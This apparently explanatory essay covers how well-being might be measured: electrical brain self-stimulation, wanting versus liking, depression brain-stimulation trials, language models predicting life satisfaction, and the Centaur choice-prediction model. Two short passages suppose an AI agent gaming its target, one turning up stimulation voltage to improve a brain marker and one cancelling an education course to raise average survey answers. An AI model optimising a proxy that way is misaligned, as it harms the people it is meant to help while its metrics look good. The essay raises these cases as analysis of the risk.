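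In 1972 Heath and a colleague reported on a young man who stimulated himself as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. The work is notorious because they were trying to change his homosexuality. Heath described the man as euphoric but quoted little from him to support that. Russell Portenoy and colleagues published a better-documented case in 1986. A woman with a thalamic electrode for chronic pain found that it also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

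### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains such behaviour by distinguishing wanting, the pull that makes an animal or person go after something, from liking, the pleasure they get when they have it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought the two necessarily went together. Most of the field then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger released by the brain's main reward pathway, produced pleasure.

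Berridge needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal would work. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so he placed liquid directly in their mouths and scored these reactions. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein then used electrodes in the hypothalamus to make rats eat eagerly. The stimulated rats showed no more signs of enjoying the food than before, and if anything gaped more. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats given drugs that raise dopamine also run faster towards sweet food and eat more of it, without a reliable change in their liking reactions.

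So a rat may press a lever because each pulse makes it want the next one, even though it looks as if it is enjoying itself. A machine that chose stimulation sites by counting presses would mostly find sites that produce craving. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson describe the brain systems behind wanting as large and robust, and those behind liking as smaller and more fragile. Liking depends less on dopamine than on the brain's own opioids, which act at small hotspots. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* places these hotspots in parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. An electrode is a crude tool for reaching them because it also activates the tissue around its tip.

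Lip-licking is also behaviour, and Berridge writes "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction and not the conscious feeling. Inferring the feeling from the reaction relies on the animals' resemblance to people, who can say what they taste. Lip-licking is therefore still a proxy for the feeling, though a better one than lever-pressing.

The history also shows that general knowledge can be wrong in ways that matter here. A system trained on the neuroscience of 1985 would have learned that dopamine produces pleasure, and would have stimulated the dopamine system to produce it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge point out that there was already reason to doubt this. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and need less of them, which nobody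 thought was true of addiction.

### The failure of BROADEN

Most recent attempts to use electrodes to make people feel better treat depression that has persisted despite at least two drugs. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. Researchers usually score the result on the Hamilton scale or the similar Montgomery–Åsberg scale, both of which a clinician fills in after an interview. On the Hamilton scale, a response generally means a fall of more than half in the score, and remission means a score below about eight.

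The neurologist Helen Mayberg and colleagues chose to stimulate the subcallosal cingulate, an area low in the front of the brain, because they had found it overactive in depressed patients and in volunteers whom they had made sad. In the first trial of its kind, they treated six patients, four of whom had responded after six months. The 2018 review *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* gives a response rate of 55% at follow-ups of up to six years. In all this early work, both patients and researchers knew the current was on.

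BROADEN, a trial sponsored by the manufacturer St. Jude Medical, tested the same target against sham treatment. Surgeons implanted electrodes in all 90 patients, but for six months only 60 of them received current, and neither the patients nor the raters knew which. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported in 2017 that 12 of the 60 responded (20%), against five of the 30 in the sham group (17%), even though the trial required only a 40% fall in depression severity to count as a response. The company had already stopped recruiting because an interim analysis suggested that the trial would fail. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points in favour of sham to 20 in favour of stimulation, so a modest benefit remains possible, but not one as large as the open trials reported. An earlier trial of another brain target, with 29 patients, found response rates of 20% with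 stimulation and 14% with sham.

After two years of stimulation, about half of the BROADEN patients had responded and about a quarter were in remission. Natural recovery is unlikely to explain this, since only about 3.5% of such patients reach remission within a year of ordinary treatment. But there was no longer a sham group for comparison, and the attention patients receive in a trial like this may have helped.

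Krystal, Chang and colleagues, in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, attribute the poor results of both trials to a lack of knowledge about individual patients. Clinicians set the dose by its immediate effects but expected the benefit weeks later, so they had no practical way to find out which site and dose suited each person. A Dutch trial supports this explanation. Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues spent up to a year adjusting the settings for each of 25 patients, ten of whom responded, then switched the current on and off under blinded conditions in 16 of the 25. Hamilton depression scores averaged 13.6 with stimulation and 23.1 without. However, patients used to a year of stimulation may well have noticed when it stopped.

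### One patient's closed loop

In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (2021), Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues spent ten days trying to learn what one patient needed. She was 36, had been severely depressed since childhood, and had tried several drug combinations and electroconvulsive therapy.

Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes across five regions on both sides of her brain. The team stimulated one site after another and asked how she felt. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that some sites reduced her anxiety, some raised her energy and some restored pleasure. Stimulating the right ventral striatum, part of the reward pathway, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials, so the team chose that site for treatment.

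They also needed a signal to show when she was unwell. While the electrodes recorded continuously, she completed 335 ratings, using sliding scales for depression and anxiety and a six-item version of the Hamilton scale. The team sorted her ratings into better and worse states and trained a program to distinguish them using 35 recordings of 15 minutes each. Using only the strength of fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, the program was 77% accurate.

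In a second operation, surgeons implanted a device already approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala to record and another in the ventral striatum to stimulate. The gamma signal accounted for 79% of the variation in a new set of her depression scores. The team then set the device to deliver six seconds of current, too weak for her to feel, whenever gamma crossed a threshold. The device detected the signal about 468 times a day, and the team capped daily treatment at 300 bursts, or half an hour in total.

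By the next morning her own rating of her depression had fallen from 77 to 23 out of 100. Her Montgomery–Åsberg score fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days, and some months later it was below 10, the usual threshold for remission. Scangos and colleagues do not present this as a test of whether the treatment works, which would need a randomised trial. The clinicians also sometimes knew what stimulation she was receiving. The wider study seeks 12 participants, according to a listing on the recruitment site Power, and includes a condition in which a sham signal triggers the current. Comparing the two conditions should show whether the mood signal matters or whether half an hour of stimulation a day would work as well at any time.

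### A signal shared by several patients

Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a signal that could be used across patients. They treated ten people at Mayberg's target, without a sham group. The average score on the 17-item Hamilton scale fell from 22.3 to 7.3 in 24 weeks, nine people responded and seven reached remission. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, was about 5, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The figure is high partly because everyone had to be severely depressed to enter the trial, which kept the starting scores close together.

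Six patients had usable recordings, and five of them recovered in the typical way. The researchers labelled each of these five patients' first four weeks "sick" and last four "stable response", based on weekly Hamilton scores. They trained a neural network on four patients and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. Given one "sick" and one "stable response" recording from the held-out patient, the network would rank them correctly about 87% of the time. In the sixth patient, who relapsed, a marker derived from this network entered the "sick" range five weeks before the Hamilton score did.

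The marker could therefore carry over to new people, at least within this small group and at this one site. The team could also tell sick weeks from recovered weeks using video of the patients' facial expressions, but only with a separate model for each person.

In one patient the marker indicated recovery well before the Hamilton score did. The answers to individual questions showed that the patient's anxiety had risen but the core symptoms of depression had not, and the psychiatrist's notes were consistent with this. The team concluded that the marker had been right. This is reasonable, but they used a more detailed report to correct the Hamilton score, and could not have decided whether to believe the marker or the score from the brain signal alone.

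Raising the voltage moved the marker towards "recovered" in the following week, but Hamilton scores did not change consistently. The brain may improve before the symptoms do, or current may shift the marker without helping the patient. In the second case, a system rewarded for a good marker would keep turning up the voltage, as Goodhart's law predicts. Short-term ratings would also mislead the system, because patients' self-ratings predictably get worse for a while before a stable recovery, as Crowell and colleagues (2015) found in *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*.

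### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, stimulated a different brain site, near the amygdala, in 26 patients in Shanghai. Half responded and 35% reached remission. Hamilton scores fell by an average of 10.1 points, about 1.4 times the spread in individual changes. These figures come from the trial's open phase. The team left the results of its blinded comparison with sham stimulation for a separate paper.

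Slow "theta" activity recorded around the time of surgery predicted Hamilton improvement at three months, accounting for 55% of the variation among 17 patients. Later recordings from ten patients had a weaker correlation, 0.42, with their Hamilton scores. But low theta did not significantly predict relief from anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure.

In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that all six patients with depression given its DeepAxtiv brain implant had responded and five had reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks (Inside BCI, *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients*, 2026). The team measured symptoms on the Hamilton scale (Faisal, *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial*, 2026). It picks a target for each patient using temporary electrodes, which in one case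 covered nine regions on each side of the brain. That patient's symptoms returned when the team switched the current off and eased when they switched it on again, though there is no report of blinding.

There was no control group. Although all six patients responded, the 95% interval for the true response rate reaches down to 54%, the average the team quotes for older forms of DBS.

### Could general knowledge replace the recordings?

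Better knowledge of the brain has already replaced some trial and error. Alagapan and colleagues targeted a point where four nerve-fibre bundles cross, which earlier patients had shown to be important. They located it in each new patient with a scan, without needing ten days of test stimulation. The neuroscientist Vladimir Litvak, commenting on the Scangos case for the Science Media Centre, thought that once clinicians know what to look for, they might be able to match patients to treatments using scans or scalp recordings instead of implanted electrodes. Stimulation from outside the skull has also made some progress. *Personalized High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for the Treatment of Depression* (Jog, Norris and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 sessions of weak current through the scalp improved mood more than sham treatment in a trial with 71 participants.

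By contrast, the DeepAxtiv team and Scangos and colleagues think that depression arises from different circuits in different people, so no general map would show where to stimulate a given patient. Their results are consistent with this view but don't establish it. The studies recorded from different brain areas, and no controlled trial has yet shown that choosing a site for each patient works better than accurately targeting a common one. Even with a shared target, Alagapan's psychiatrists raised the voltage at different times for different patients.

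There is also little data here for general modelling. Any system trained on text can draw on the published literature, but the literature doesn't include the brain recordings, and the average response rate that the DeepAxtiv team cites is based on only about 429 patients worldwide. Surgeons already make similar recordings in people with epilepsy for other reasons, and these could supply some of the missing data.

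The need for self-reports is harder to remove than the need for electrodes. A perfect physical model of the brain could predict tomorrow's gamma activity without indicating which patterns a person would call misery. People have to report how they feel, as Scangos's patient did 335 times. If the link between brain activity and reported feelings proves much the same in everyone, a few hundred volunteers could establish it for all later patients, who would need only occasional checks. The link found so far is with depression scores, so a machine built to maximise pleasure would have to collect reports of pleasure and search for the brain activity that matches them.

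## Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Brain-stimulation researchers have detailed self-reports from a few dozen patients, while survey organisations have hundreds of thousands of answers to a single question about life satisfaction. Language models train on text that includes much of the resulting survey research. Life satisfaction is therefore a convenient case for measuring how much of the necessary knowledge an agent would already have.

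### What an answer of seven means

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people how satisfied they are "with your life as a whole these days" on a scale from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Most official surveys now use 0 to 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, breaks answering into four steps. People usually take only seconds to decide what matters in a life, collect evidence about their own, weigh it all up, and turn the result into a number.

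The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang think that researchers draw conclusions from average survey scores that the answers don't support. Suppose a survey allows three answers, 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and the other half 3. If the answers are evenly spaced, both groups average 2. But an answer of 3 only means "more than 2", and the survey doesn't establish how much more. With the same answers, group B averages 2.5 and is happier than A if the top answer is worth 4, but averages 1.75 and is less happy if it is worth 2.5.

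Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, set out when researchers can avoid this problem. Without assumptions about spacing, researchers can be sure that one group has the higher average only if, at every point on the scale, at least as large a share of that group as of the other answers above that point. Group B has more people than A at both the top and the bottom, so neither group meets this condition. In large samples real groups almost never meet it, and the data from nine prominent areas of happiness research did not. The difficulty remains even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Lang would rather have governments track suicide, longevity, morbidity and environmental damage.

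One reply is that the numbers predict what people do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a step from 3 to 4 changed the chance of leaving by about as much as a step from 7 to 8. If the top answers were worth far more than even spacing implies, the line would probably bend. This isn't conclusive, because the urge to leave might also rise unevenly with dissatisfaction, and the two kinds of unevenness could cancel out. Kaiser also told INET Oxford, in *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that nobody knew whether the result would hold in low- and middle-income countries.

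Still, the finding makes it less likely that an agent could model behaviour well without learning anything about satisfaction. An employer's system that learned to predict resignations would also learn something about how people feel at work. Life satisfaction ratings are also linked to suicide, one of Lang's preferred indicators. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* mentions a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of it over the next 20 years.

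Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, looked at the spacing directly by asking people in Britain and the United States to drag the numbers of a 0–10 scale along a line until the gaps matched those they had in mind when answering. Each person's unevenness score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 for even spacing and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average score was 0.17.

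That figure helps show when the ordering problem matters. In the example, the two groups have equal averages with even spacing, so any unevenness puts one ahead. If 40% of group B instead answered 1 and 60% answered 3, B would lead by 0.2 points with even spacing. Group A would overtake it only if the top answer were worth less than about 2.67. The unevenness score at that point is 0.2, a little above the average person's.

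Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on well-being, with about 28,000 estimated effects. About a quarter of the effects could change sign under a plausible spacing, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. The effects of income and unemployment mostly kept their signs, but the ratio between them changed a lot. An agent could be fairly confident that money goes with higher satisfaction and unemployment with lower, but have little idea how much money makes up for a lost job, which it would need to know to divide a budget.

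### Differences in how people use the scale

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how much people differ in their use of a scale by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences that were correlated with demographics. They describe each person by a "shifter" and a "stretcher", roughly where someone centres the scale and how much of it they use. Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that differences in how people space the numbers on a scale were mostly unrelated to their observable characteristics. The two results are compatible, since people could agree about the gaps between numbers but disagree about where an ordinary life belongs on the scale.

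Barrington-Leigh describes a simpler habit, in which some people, especially those with less education, use only the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Someone who would give an 8 on the full scale says 10. This could explain why extra schooling has long seemed to do little or nothing for life satisfaction once researchers allow for income. When Barrington-Leigh's model corrects for the rounding, the estimated benefit of education rises, and that of income rises somewhat.

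The scale a person uses to rate her life can also change. The forum post *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* gives the hypothetical example of someone who has always rated herself 8 out of 10, then has an experience that shows her how much better life can be. She now thinks of herself as 8 out of 50, although her life has not got worse. The questionnaire cannot record this change.

### The study of 64,000 respondents

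Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested whether language models could predict people's reported life satisfaction from other facts about them. They drew 1,000 people at random from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. For each person they wrote a profile that gave the country and up to 46 other items, such as age, income, health, work, religion, trust in the police and how much freedom they felt they had. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each predicted a life satisfaction score from each profile, without seeing the person's real answer.

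For comparison, the team fitted two regressions to 80% of the respondents with their real answers included. One was ordinary least squares and the other was lasso, a variant that drops variables that add little. They compared all the methods on the remaining 20%, about 12,800 people. On average, the regressions were wrong by 1.37 points, GPT and Llama by 1.57, and Gemma, the worst, by 1.80.

All the methods were least accurate for unhappy people, those who had answered 4 or below, and this weakness was greater in the language models than in the regressions. The language models' predictions were bunched too closely around the average. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), a preprint of the study, gives the standard deviation of the real answers as 2.28, against 1.07 to 1.36 for the four models. An agent that used these predictions to find the people who most need help would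 overlook many of them.

### Reading the gap

If the real answers followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone without using the profiles would be wrong by about 1.8 points on average. The regressions reduced that error by about 0.45 points, and the best language models, GPT and Llama, reduced it by about 0.25. These two models therefore achieved somewhat more than half of the regressions' improvement using only general knowledge, while Gemma achieved almost none.

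The gap of 0.20 to 0.43 points between the regressions and the models estimates the goal-specific knowledge that the survey answers supplied, but it probably overstates what the models lacked. Gemma's average prediction was 6.0 when the true average was 7.0, and a few hundred survey answers would be enough to correct that kind of error. The prompt also used a scale from 0 to 10, although the survey scale starts at 1. Converting Gemma's average to the survey's scale would raise it to 6.4, so the prompt may be part of the reason its predictions were too low.

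The missing knowledge also looks cheap to collect. The regressions were fitted to about 51,000 answers, but they would probably have predicted nearly as well with far fewer. By a standard rule of thumb, a regression with 200 coefficients fitted to 10,000 people has an expected squared error only about 2% higher than with unlimited data. A survey of 10,000 people is a modest expense for a government, and an agent would have to pay for one only occasionally.

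Even with the data, the regressions' error was about three-quarters as large as the error from guessing the average for everyone. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that questionnaires rarely record a recent divorce, bereavement or trauma. People also use the scale differently from one another, and the same person might answer differently on another day. A linear regression on 46 items is hardly the best possible predictor, so a better model might bring the error below 1.37 points.

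More detailed information about each person can reduce the error. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans. They measured how well each simulation matched the person's survey answers, relative to how consistently that person answered the same questions twice. Simulations built from interviews came close to that standard, and those built from demographics alone did worse. This method requires an interview with every individual, even if the general model improves.

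### Which facts the models misjudged

The team also compared each item's weight in the models' predictions with its weight in the real answers. The models generally got the direction right. They gave too little weight to perceived freedom, which is strongly correlated with satisfaction in the survey, and underestimated the difference between poor and rich respondents. They exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and the importance people attach to democracy. Except for Claude, they also gave too much weight to education, according to the preprint.

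A smaller study in China found similar misjudgements about personality. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a DeepSeek model to simulate 2,943 participants who matched the demographics of a national survey. The simulated participants were less happy than the real ones. Extraversion was associated with greater happiness among the real participants but with lower happiness among the simulated ones.

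If Barrington-Leigh is right that people with little schooling give inflated answers, the survey understates the effect of education on satisfaction. The models' high weight on education would then be wrong for predicting answers, but perhaps not far off for how satisfied people are. An agent that wants to forecast answers should use the regression's weight, but one that wants people to be satisfied might do better with a weight between the regression's and the models'. Collecting more answers to the same question wouldn't help it choose that weight.

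The models were worse at predicting differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. The models missed that Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. They also placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average.

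Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame the models' errors on the training text, most of which comes from rich countries with good internet access. Errors were larger in poorer, less connected and more unequal countries. But people's answers also tend to vary more in poorer countries, which would make any predictor's errors larger there. The models' treatment of income is better evidence for the explanation. Income matters more for satisfaction in less developed countries, but all four models gave it nearly the same effect everywhere.

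### Unicorns, dinosaurs and a one-sentence correction

To find out why the models made these mistakes, the team invented some influences on life satisfaction. In one scenario, fake research papers written by another AI model reported that listening to unicorn voices every day raises satisfaction and that having a dinosaur companion lowers it. The scenario also included five intermediate statements that the papers did not mention, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The researchers put the papers in the models' prompts and added each of the seven statements in turn to 300 real profiles. They did this for four such scenarios, which made 8,400 prompts per model.

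With GPT, Gemma and Llama, predicted satisfaction changed gradually along the series, including for the statements the papers had left out. The gradient reversed when the researchers reversed the papers' findings, and papers on unrelated inventions produced no gradient. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction but too weakly to distinguish from no effect.

The team concludes that the models rely on similarity of wording instead of understanding. The experiment shows that the models extend a finding to things that sound alike, but it is less clear whether this is an error. A person who had read that unicorn voices make people happier, and believed it, might reasonably expect messages from other mythical beings to help too, and there are no facts about unicorns to prove them wrong. The experiment also does not establish whether the same habit explains why the models give too much weight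 to education.

Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. The researchers then tried to correct this error by adding one sentence to the prompt, a real finding that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower life satisfaction than many other regions. Predictions for all four countries fell below the American level and moved closer to the survey results, though a gap remained. Predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the sentence did not name them.

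National averages of life satisfaction are publicly available, so this fact was very probably in Claude's training data, but Claude did not apply it. Some of the gap between the models and the regressions may therefore come from a failure to use knowledge the models already had. That part would be easier to close than a gap caused by missing data, but because of the side effects in other regions, someone would have to check each correction against survey answers.

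### Newer models

The four models were small and dated from 2024 and early 2025. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), Powdthavee, who co-wrote the study, repeated part of it by giving profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories to six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This time the test used the survey's own question and its scale of 1 to 10.

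The predictions were still too uniform. Among people at the same income level, real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. Gemini's was 1.64, 24% lower, and the other five models' were between 53% and 60% lower. Even good forecasts should vary less than real answers. If the facts in a profile account for 40% of the variance in people's answers, the best possible guesses have a standard deviation only √0.4, or 63%, as large as that of the answers. Powdthavee's regressions also produced a narrower range of predictions. But five of the six models' predictions were much narrower than that, and Gemini's wider spread doesn't by itself make it more accurate. Powdthavee compared spreads and slopes instead of average errors, so it is still unknown whether these models' average error would be below 1.57 points.

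The newer models do reproduce some fairly subtle patterns. Satisfaction varies more among poor people than rich people, more among the unemployed than the employed, and more among people who feel little control over their lives than those who feel more. All six models showed each of these differences. After adjusting for the narrower overall spread of their predictions, Claude and DeepSeek almost exactly matched the rate at which variation falls with income.

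Unlike in the earlier study, the models did not underestimate how much satisfaction rises with income. Actual satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step on the ten-step income scale, and the models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28. This doesn't prove that the predictions have improved, because the earlier study adjusted for people's other characteristics and these figures are unadjusted.

In Powdthavee's data, the recorded income step and life satisfaction are nearly identical for many Iraqi respondents, which looks more like an error in the data than a real pattern. Both studies used the same wave of the survey, so some of the models' apparent mistakes about Iraq may come from the survey data instead.

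Other research offers little evidence that newer models are better at this kind of task. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 language models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 68 questions about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. They scored how closely each model's simulated sample resembled the real one. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored clearly worse than an earlier one, and in none was it clearly better. The best model did about as well as a simple statistical simulation fitted to other employees' answers.

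The poor results may be due more to the profiles than to the models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a regression to real employees' answers and used it to predict each person's answers. Its predictions were only 1% better than those made by ignoring the profile and using the overall frequency of each answer. Age, job and education were very weak predictors of an employee's answers, so even a perfect model could not have learned much from them. The World Values Survey profiles contain more relevant facts, which is presumably why the regressions on life satisfaction did better.

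### From predicting an answer to changing it

Even perfect predictions of everyone's life satisfaction would not show an agent how to raise it. Perceived freedom is a strong predictor, but respondents rate their freedom on a ten-point scale just before they rate their life satisfaction, and someone who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for both. Being content may also make people feel freer. The correlation helps a forecaster whatever its cause, but an agent that gave people more freedom would raise their satisfaction only to the extent that freedom causes it.

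To get closer to an agent's question, Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 profiles. For each step up in income, Claude Sonnet 5's prediction rose by 0.15 points, compared with 0.26 across the real profiles. In effect, the model attributed a little over half of the difference between richer and poorer people to income itself, and the rest to things that go with it, such as education and secure work. That is the right sort of adjustment, but the experiment changed only the descriptions, not anyone's actual income. The survey interviewed each person only once, so it can't show how their satisfaction would have changed if they had received more money.

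Finding out takes experiments, and models have some general knowledge about those too. Powdthavee cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which language models ranked the effects of experimental treatments in roughly the right order but misjudged their size. An agent choosing among a few policies could make some progress with the ranking alone if they cost the same, but would need the sizes if their costs differed. Powdthavee also cites a finding that the apparent realism of a model's simulated answers is only weakly related to how well it estimates treatment effects. A good score on a test like the 64-country study would therefore be poor grounds for trusting a model's advice.

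Even an experiment can leave it unclear whether average happiness rose. One of Bond and Lang's examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that used a lottery to help poor families move to better neighbourhoods. They found that whether the programme increased average happiness depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of happiness, which cannot be determined from people's answers.

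An agent that acts on people's answers can also change how they answer. If Barrington-Leigh is right, a course that made adults better with numbers would lead some people who used to round an 8 up to 10 to say 8 instead. Their reported satisfaction would fall by two points even though their lives had stayed the same or improved, so an agent that maximised the average answer would have a reason to cancel the course.

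## Centaur and other models that predict people's choices

An agent that can't rely on people's answers about their satisfaction could look at their choices instead. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and psychologists have recorded millions of choices in the laboratory. Researchers can use these records to measure how well a language model predicts people's behaviour before training it to do so. But a system might predict every choice a person makes without being able to identify what the person wants.

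### Ten million choices as text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a data set of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote each person's session as plain text. For an experiment in which people decided which trees to plant in two imaginary gardens, the text gives the instructions, then the leafiness and branchiness of each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they received. Other experiments test memory, or how people learn which of several slot machines pays best.

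The team then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They left the original parameters unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They trained the model to predict only the words recording participants' choices, not the experimenters' instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

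The researchers scored Centaur by negative log-likelihood. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. If it gave probability p to the response the person actually made, its score for that choice is −ln p. The researchers averaged these scores, and a lower average is better. A model that is certain and right scores 0, and one that divides its probability evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. An average score L converts back into a probability as e^(−L). This is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual responses, so a confident mistake lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that gave 90% to one actual response and 10% to the next would average 1.20, which converts to 30%, while the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 50%.

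Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. They compared it to Llama without the fine-tuning and to specialised models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama, not fine-tuned | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
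| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

On familiar experiments, Llama came close to the specialised models without any training on Psych-101, although the team had fitted those models to the training participants' choices. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the specialised models because psychologists normally fit them to each individual, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Still, a network trained only to predict text already had much of the predictive ability that decades of work on these tasks had produced, perhaps partly because its training text included papers about them.

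Centaur's result on logical reasoning improves on a very low base. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which usually offers five answers. If these questions did too, spreading the probability evenly would have given each answer 20%.

### General and specific learning

We can't tell from Centaur alone how much of its accuracy came from Llama's size and how much from the fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, varied the two separately by fine-tuning fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on the same data. They averaged over 38 tasks instead of over individual choices, so their scores can't be compared with those in the table. On their measure, a reproduction of Centaur scores 0.524.

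Before fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.731, which means it gave people's actual choices a probability of about 48%. Fine-tuning brought it to 0.528, or 59%, almost level with Centaur. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 started at 0.647, or 52%, and reached 0.509, or 60%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the small model by 11 percentage points, while the model 23 times its size was only four points better before fine-tuning and one point better after. Oh and Gobet conclude that fine-tuning matters roughly ten times more than size on these familiar experiments.

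The larger model had less to gain from fine-tuning because it already predicted people better. Before fine-tuning, each tenfold increase in size improved the Qwen3 score by 0.062. Fine-tuning improved the 14-billion model's score by 0.138, so if the trend held, a model about 170 times larger, with about 2.4 trillion parameters, would match its fine-tuned score without training on any of the data. This is a long extrapolation from five models, but it suggests that the division between general and specific knowledge depends on the size of the general model, and that the specific part shrinks slowly as that model grows.

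The specific part also takes less data to learn than ten million choices would suggest. Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times, which improved the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Subtracting these improvements from the total gain shows that the first sixteenth, about 670,000 choices, had already brought two-thirds of it. Some of this learning may have little to do with psychology, because a base model also has to learn how these transcripts are laid out and how erratic people are when they press keys for an hour.

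The results were different when Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The scores of their eight most comparable models ranged from 1.033 (36%) to 0.788 (45%), a much wider spread than on familiar tasks, and larger models did better. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.869 (42%) without fine-tuning, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat it. In new situations, a large general model usually predicted choices better than a small one fine-tuned on ten million relevant choices. An agent trying to change how people feel would often face new situations, because it would be looking for actions that nobody had tried.

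A good description of a task can replace some of the training on it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, studied a task in which people choose between two options that usually, but not always, lead to different second choices. They gave other language models documents about the structure of the task, and some of these models fit people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, without being fine-tuned on the task. This method requires such documents, but they take almost no effort to obtain for a well-studied task.

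### Assistants and the base models beneath them

Most people who use AI to predict behaviour use an assistant rather than a base model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether this matters, using Psych-201, a data set of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Psych-201 is larger than Psych-101 and includes a wider range of ages and nationalities.

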